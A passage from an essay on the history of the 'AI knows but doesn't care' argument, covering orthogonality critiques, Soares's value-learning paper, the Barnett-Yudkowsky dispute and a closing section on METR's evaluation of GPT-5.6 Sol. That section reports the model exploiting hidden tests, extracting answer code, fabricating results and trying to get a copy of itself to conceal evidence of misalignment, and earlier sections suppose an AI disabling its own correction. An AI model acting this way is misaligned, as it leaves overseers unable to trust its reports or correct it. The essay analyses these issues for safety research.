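4. The AI knows what its makers wanted. No paper defends this at length. The 2010 overview for newcomers implies it by warning that an AI might imitate benevolence, and Yampolskiy and Fox come near it when they distinguish predicting moral answers from having moral motives.
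5. The AI keeps its goal all the same. Fox and Shulman's paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter and Bostrom's paper all support this, and Omohundro had argued for it in 2008.
6. Pursuing the goal gives the AI reason to take resources that people need and to prevent people from interfering. The 2010 overview, Muehlhauser and Salamon and Bostrom supply this.

It follows that the AI will do people serious harm, although it knows that they don't want it to.

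An AI that misunderstood what its makers wanted could be just as dangerous as one that knew and did not care. The argument assumes that the AI knows because many people expect a sufficiently clever AI to notice a mistake in its goals and correct it, and the argument has to show that noticing would not be enough.

The orthogonality thesis, in the second premise, is also mainly a defence. If engineers do install a bad goal in a very capable AI, and the AI keeps it, then such an AI is obviously possible, so the thesis adds nothing to the probability of harm. It answers critics who say that an intelligent being would not have such a goal, and that therefore the engineers must have failed to make the AI intelligent or the AI must have dropped the goal.

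Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose someone is certain of the orthogonality thesis, and also certain that any superintelligence will understand its makers. She gives a probability of 0.5 to an AI that people can't stop, 0.4 to a seriously wrong goal in such an AI, 0.8 to the AI's keeping it, and 0.5 to serious harm as a result. Her probability of disaster is

$$0.5\times0.4\times0.8\times0.5=0.08$$

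If she comes to think that engineers would install a seriously wrong goal only one time in a hundred, the figure falls to 0.002, even though she is as certain of the thesis as before.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller edited the journal issue in which Bostrom's paper appeared, and nine years later he co-wrote one of the best-known criticisms of how people had used it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the case for alarm to the premises that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means the general intelligence people have, but more of it, and in the second it means only skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't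 follow.

Müller and Cannon then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the AI has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals. A person brought up to value nothing but counting sand could think it over and stop, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If the AI has only instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the game and notice, for example, that it needs electricity. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can do this couldn't also ask whether winning is worth the trouble. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that can supposedly think that it will not win if someone turns it off, but can't think that some things matter more than winning. They write that the line between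 these two thoughts "seems to be arbitrary".

One good objection to the institute's evidence is that Fox and Shulman used AIXI as their model of an intelligent agent, and AIXI cannot revise its reward function. AIXI is therefore weak evidence of what an agent that could revise its reward function would do.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and co-author of the 2020 paper about the AI that rewrites its own goal, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider every thought on the list without accepting them all. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. To a program that wants only to win at Go, "better" means more wins, so it would reject the idea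 that something matters more. A paperclip-maker that considered caring about ecosystems instead would judge the change by the number of paperclips it would produce, as in *Value is Fragile*.

This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. Electricity affects how many games the program wins and honour does not, so a search for anything that affects winning would find electricity but not honour. But the answer works only for a machine with a fixed final goal, as Häggström partly concedes. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip-maker couldn't rise above its narrow view and choose a worthier goal, he replied that its goal would then have been paperclips until something worthier came along, and never simply paperclips. Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. It also does not show which kind of machine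 engineers will build.

He suggests that people may change their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than a paperclip-maker. That may be true of some people, but it is convenient to believe it of everyone who changes their goals.

Müller and Cannon consider repairing the argument by supposing that an AI could see that its goals were wrong but lack the motivation to act otherwise, which is close to the idea that an AI could know human values and not care about them. They object that this supposition needs defending, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, or would be dangerous. But the smiling AI is strongly motivated to pursue smiles and lacks only a moral motive.

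The repair also doesn't have to mention two kinds of intelligence, because the six premises concern only whether the abilities an AI would need to overpower people include one that would lead it to give up a bad goal. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design it or use it badly. On that view, the practical danger remains even if most of their criticism is right.

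### Moral truths that move a machine

The other long-standing objection is that a superintelligence would discover what is right and therefore do it. Häggström points out that this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it a probability above zero, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

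Ordinary internalism allows that someone who judges he ought to visit his aunt may have some motivation to go and still stay at home. The hopeful argument requires something stronger, an AI that always acts on its moral judgments. Häggström imagines telling the Go program that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. The program could agree and kill them anyway, since it cares about Go and not about commandments.

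Even if all three requirements hold, the morally right outcome might be bad for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, a perfectly moral AI might convert all available matter, including people, into something like the tiny blissful minds in Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom suggested that designers who could choose might compromise by letting the machine convert nearly everything but keeping the Milky Way for people.

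*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AIs will agree about them, and an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whatever its designers wanted. But the comparison with mathematics helps explain only how an AI could know moral truths, not why it would act on them, since a machine can prove a theorem and do nothing about it. *Against Coercion* also contrasts moral laws with physical ones because people can break moral laws, and people often do so knowingly.

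There may be a middle case between a single true morality and complete freedom in what goals an AI can have. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI revises it, and asks where it could come to rest. Under the orthogonality thesis it could stop almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it could stop in only one place. If there were a moderate number of stopping places, engineers would have to find out which were good for people and choose a starting goal near one of those.

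### Machines that seem to share our values

Recent critics rely less on moral truth and more on how intelligence develops. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

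That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a mind by adding a goal to a finished, neutral intelligence, but a poor reason to expect the mind's values to match ours. A spider's perception is as closely tied to its needs as a person's is, but those needs do not include the welfare of flies. If training gives an AI its abilities and values together, the values will depend on the training.

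*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) claims to have evidence against the orthogonality thesis. It tested AI models on decisions from science fiction, and the results seem to show that a system approaching general intelligence naturally acquires common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. Such a trend cannot refute a claim about what is possible, though it could show that dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are rare. But developers usually train AI models both to solve problems and to give acceptable answers to ethical questions, so the two abilities could improve together without either producing the other. Common sense may also be only knowledge, which an AI could have without being motivated to act on it.

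The same researchers had an AI model classify why fictional machines made bad decisions. The most common reason was misinterpretation of directives, at 14.8 per cent, while lack of empathy accounted for only 0.5 per cent. This suggests that novelists and screenwriters also find it easier to imagine a machine that misunderstands people than one that doesn't care about them.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a more serious objection, which threatens the premise that the makers give the AI the wrong goal. It argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to give it goals as crudely as the paperclip stories suppose. It draws on Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that language models show a high degree of moral understanding, and concludes that such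 models are much less likely to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals.

Understanding alone can't explain why the models do what people mean, since a lawyer who exploits a loophole also understands what was meant. The models' training must also have given them a disposition to act on that understanding. But if ordinary training can do that, the objection is nearly as strong as before. The makers don't have to write human values down, so the length of a description of them matters much less than in 2011.

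The six premises then depend on what the training has produced. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that goals may not carry over fully to new situations, and that bad goals may be hard to detect because an AI could have reason to hide them. In most tests, an AI that wants to do what people mean would look the same as one that does what they mean only to get something else, as the smiling AI did while it was weak.

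## 2013 to 2026: How the papers were read afterwards

By the end of 2012 the institute's researchers had implied in several papers that an AI could know human values and not care about them, but only Yampolskiy and Fox had come close to saying so in one sentence. The institute soon stated the claim more directly. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, published a LessWrong post titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Two years later the claim appeared on the first page of a technical report, the last of six explaining MIRI's research agenda.

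In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in the goal stops it from stealing resources, overrunning the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Its makers wanted a cure without any of this, but Soares writes that even a system clever enough to work that out "is not compelled to act accordingly". He compares this to people using contraception although they know why sexual desire evolved. So engineers have to build a system that pursues their intentions as well as understanding them.

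Soares's wording is more exact than that of 2010 to 2012. Fox and Shulman had written about knowledge and benevolence in general. The overview for newcomers left its readers to piece the point together, and Muehlhauser and Helm's genie "recognizes" only precise specifications, which sounds like a failure to understand. Soares says that the machine knows its makers' intentions and that knowing them isn't enough. He also drops the idea of a machine that takes its instructions too literally. In his account, the agent interprets its goals correctly, but the goals contain no information about some of the things people care about.

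Soares's example is Hibbard's 2001 plan, and he notes that Hibbard had since acknowledged its flaw. Suppose a system's goal is to have as many human-shaped objects as possible that look happy. The goal leaves out the objects' size and whether they have any moral worth, though people care about both. Nobody would notice the omission, because until now nearly all such objects have been people about two metres tall. If the system had, say, 70 million kilograms of material, it could make a million figures of 70 kilograms each or 70 billion figures of one gram, and the one-gram figures would meet its goal better. Soares takes the general rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables, and its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

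Patching the goal wouldn't help, just as it didn't help the owner of the Outcome Pump. If the makers ruled out dolls and drugs, Soares writes, the system would still maximise the same count, and might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains instead. Simple search programs already find solutions that nobody considered. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used one to design an oscillating circuit, and it turned the tracks on its own motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. That program had no model of what its designers wanted, so the example illustrates only the problem of specifying goals.

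Soares would rather have the system learn what to value from labelled examples, as it might learn to recognise cats. Such a system could still know what people value without caring about it. If it currently rates the dolls highly, it may correctly predict that further examples will lower the rating and that it will then make fewer dolls. If it can remove the part of itself that learns from examples, it will, for the same reason that a machine built to satisfy today's desires would delete the part that updates them. The system lacks corrigibility, which means accepting correction, and Soares wrote that nobody yet had a complete proposal for building it in.

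A learner could also ask about the wrong things. Soares imagines one that spends a week questioning its operators about wind patterns and another about elevation, and asks whether the happy-looking figures need brains only long after everyone has lost interest. With a good enough model of people, it could work out without asking that they care more about the brains than the wind. It would still need a way to turn that knowledge into its own ratings of outcomes.

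### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

The 2016 revision of Soares's paper warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Matthew Barnett quoted this sentence against the institute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that March, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended, even when their literal words asked for something else. Barnett thought this made part of the institute's problem look easier than its researchers had said.

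Barnett accepted that the institute had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He was writing about the "value identification problem", the task of producing something engineers can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it might lie or say nothing when asked for a judgment. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, and Barnett rated them close to an average person's. He argued that engineers could soon ask a successor about any outcome and treat the answer as a "human value function".

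For the smiling AI, this would mean asking a language model to rate the surgery and the jokes. It would presumably give the surgery 0 and the jokes 10, the same scores as the intended goal, which the AI with the written goal never consulted. The engineers could then use these ratings in place of the smile count. Getting an AI to care about the ratings would remain a separate task, as Barnett says. He complains that the institute had once called both tasks hard and now spoke as if it had only ever worried about the second.

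Barnett's best evidence comes from after 2012. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also divided the work into designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's search for actions to the result. Barnett takes these to be the two tasks. Barnett didn't expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling cauldrons, and he offered to bet on the related prediction that they would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

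One reply on the page says that people had misunderstood the cauldron example, and that the broom does understand "fill". According to the reply, the example is meant to show how hard it is to write down *any* preference ordering over states of the world that a machine could maximise to get a small job done without serious side effects. This is a fair account of the difficulty, which is one of specification. The same commenter imagines a critic answering that people already train AI systems to do small jobs safely, and a defender replying that this will stop working once the systems can make plans that people can't supervise.

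### What the papers had said

Yudkowsky replied sharply that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling something as simple as what a person will approve of, and that anyone whose close reading showed otherwise had arrived at a contradiction and should start again. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences differs from getting it into its predictions, and that the institute had always meant the first. Barnett answered, correctly, that he had never said otherwise. Soares recalled people taking it for granted that an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what it needed to about value, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

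The papers of 2010 to 2012 support Yudkowsky on the point he was defending. The AI that imitates benevolence in the 2010 overview knows what people want. So do the one that could pass a moral test in Yampolskiy and Fox's paper and the one that outweighs people's frowns in the email Yudkowsky cited in 2011. Only one sentence from the period, Muehlhauser and Helm's about what the genie recognises, clearly suggests that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and their chapter implies the opposite elsewhere.

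The papers support Barnett's point equally well. Soares has long held that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part. Nobody could have learned this from the earlier papers. Frankena's list, the smiling faces, the blissful digital minds and the people made content to lie on the floor all concern a badly chosen goal that the machine pursues faithfully. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper is about how much an AI has to inherit from human values, and it barely discusses how to make a machine adopt a goal at all. Someone who read only the institute's academic work would have concluded that choosing the goal was a large part of the problem, and would have been right to see an easier way of choosing it as good news.

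Bensinger came close to granting this. He told another reader that, in retrospect, the institute should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its makers are training it towards. He also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match humans in general science.

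Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle a question of timing. A commenter called gallabytes argued that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and that the dispute was over what AIs would understand before then, while their makers could still use the understanding. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If he believed that, he had little reason to plan for a machine that understood English and was still too weak to be dangerous. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, pointed out that the remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other, and that it might still prove right within a few decades. But engineers have had a period in which they could work with an AI that understands language, which the remark gave little reason to expect.

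Bensinger thought this period was worth much less than Barnett did. He asked for specific ways that good language skills would help people control a superintelligence eight years later. One answer was to make a system reason in written English, so that people can read its thoughts. The institute had tried something similar in its Visible Thoughts Project, and Bensinger accepted that such research might help a little without solving the main problem.

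### Whether a short goal is an easy goal

Kolmogorov complexity makes the rest of the disagreement more exact. Yudkowsky's papers relied on $K(V)$, the length of the shortest full description of human values $V$. If an AI already has a detailed model of the world, $W$, the relevant quantity may be

$$K(V\mid W)$$

which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $V$ when it can also consult $W$. A commenter made this point, and another put it more plainly. The complexity of value was supposed to make a good goal a tiny target, but a few lines of code can now say "call GPT and ask it what's good".

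If $V$ takes 8,000 bits, as assumed earlier, and an instruction pointing to human values inside $W$ takes 100, the chance of finding the right instruction by tossing coins is about one in $10^{30}$. That is far better than one in $2^{8000}$ but still hopeless, so training has to steer the AI to the right instruction, and there are wrong ones of about the same length. "What people want", "what people will say they want" and "what the person marking the answer will accept" are all short to state for an AI that knows people well. Good behaviour in training may not show which of these the AI has learned, because they nearly always agree there.

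A defender of the institute replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Other readers found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slower than the machine, knows less, and can't follow its reasoning, whereas a language model could form part of the machine and work from everything it knows. They were right about the stranger, but the analogy was also meant to show that an adviser, however good, is useless to a machine that has no reason to take the advice.

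The defender's explanation of why caring should be harder to produce than knowing was close to Arbital's explanation of why an AI would learn facts and not values. Reality "bites back" at false beliefs, but a mind can be an excellent chemist without caring about human welfare.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that in machine learning the developers decide which errors are penalized. If half the training examples reward an AI for acting well, training penalizes bad conduct as reliably as false beliefs. This is a strong objection, and it roughly describes how developers had made GPT-4 helpful. The defender replied with the example of an AI that is trained to make as much diamond as possible but ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get more digits, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want, it makes just as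 many diamonds as an AI that wants diamonds for their own sake. Training rewards both equally. The AI's understanding of its makers protects its bad goal from correction, because it uses that understanding to perform well. Rewarding good conduct therefore isn't guaranteed to produce good motives, though nobody in the thread had evidence about how often training would produce an AI like this.

A reader, Stephen McAleese, described how knowledge can enter the process that shapes an AI's behaviour. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the AI to score well by it. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, so it should contain everything the language model knows about people. Hibbard's plan had the same structure, with a smile recogniser in the role of the reward model, but the reward model draws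 on far more knowledge. The outcome still depends on whether the AI comes to want the things the reward model scores highly or only the high score.

Yudkowsky doubted that a model of human moral talk was the right thing to put in charge of a superintelligence. He wanted goals such as corrigibility or low impact on the world, which he thought were missing from the training data because people don't have those values. Another commenter replied that people discuss such ideas all the time, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "make sure you keep doing what these people say". Yudkowsky also thought the way AI had developed was bad news overall, because nobody can easily see what goes on inside a trained network. That worry is newer than the papers, and the 2010 overview had expressed hope that inspecting the machine could show what it was trying to do.

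Another participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them, and what a critic would expect to see if the model did care. The question is awkward for the institute's defenders, because a gap between knowing and caring that nothing could reveal would be a poor basis for a forecast. One reader, Vojta Kovarik, gave a usable answer. He thought current models did care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the problem was to make *powerful* AIs care robustly. He wanted to see that a model didn't also care about other things, that it hadn't learned to please people instead of helping them, and that it still behaved well when it had to try much harder. Bensinger's genie would fail all of these tests. Language models might pass or fail them to various degrees, so researchers could learn something from experiments.

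### A model that breaks the rules of its tests

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered Kovarik's last condition in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

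METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task disallows as cheating. In one case, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions, which revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected such attempts more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

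| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these measurements as robust. The cheating is more relevant here than the time horizon. A test suite is a proxy for working software, as a count of smiles was a proxy for happiness, and Sol sometimes aimed to pass the tests rather than write working software.

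Hard tasks are the place to look for this. Let $q$ be a model's chance of passing a test honestly and $r$ its chance of passing by cheating. Leaving aside the risk of being caught, an agent that wants only to pass will cheat whenever

$$r>q$$

while an agent that wants to give the user working software won't cheat at any value of $r$. On an easy task with $q=0.95$ and $r=0.6$, both do honest work and nobody can tell them apart. On a hard one with $q=0.1$, only the first cheats. So a long record of doing what people mean on ordinary requests, which was Barnett's evidence about GPT-4, is compatible with either kind of agent. When METR left out Sol's cheating attempts it had no data at all for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That fits the first agent, although long tasks also offer more opportunities to cheat.

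Cheating alone doesn't prove that Sol knows it is doing what people don't want. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, and a model might suppose that the user wants it to pass the tests. This explanation fits less well with some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hiding something makes sense only if one expects others to object to it. In its system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model cheating and "fabricating research results", as R&D World reports. Nobody who asks for research wants invented results, and it is hard to believe that a model able to do the research doesn't know this.

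These incidents are better examples of the gap than the golem, or a student's program that won't preheat the oven, because the system can say in plain English what people want. They also help separate the two sides of the 2023 dispute. If someone described one of Sol's exploits to it and asked whether the user would approve, Sol might well say no. Barnett could count that answer as a correct output of the value function, and Yudkowsky could point out that the function didn't decide what Sol did.

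They don't show that Sol is the kind of agent that the papers described. Dewey's proof that every agent can take the form of a utility maximiser applies to Sol too, so its behaviour is no evidence for or against the general form. The question is whether a *simple* and *stable* goal explains what it does. For current models as a group, there is some evidence against this. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The models did it to varying degrees, and small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Rewording a request could affect the smiling AI's behaviour only by changing its estimates, such as how closely people were watching. A model whose behaviour changes greatly with the wording looks more like a collection of habits triggered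 by different situations. But a model can also infer from the wording what the user wants, or whether anyone will check, so the result doesn't rule out a steadier goal.

The tests also don't bear on the claim that an AI would defend its goals. METR was testing a model that its makers could still retrain, restrict or withdraw, so cheating at a coding task falls short of refusing to be changed. The closest behavior METR reported was the model's attempts at concealment. METR didn't think that Sol met OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement or could fully automate AI research.

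METR found the overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. If OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's internal monitoring of the model and to its decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

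The same reasoning makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR says that if future models misbehaved much less, it might become *more* concerned, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose someone thinks the next round of training is equally likely to make a model honest or better at hiding, and that either change would cut detected cases by 90 per cent. Seeing that fall would give her no reason to favour either explanation. An AI that was only imitating benevolence would also have few detected cases. METR thinks that testing a finished model before its release cannot settle the question, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.
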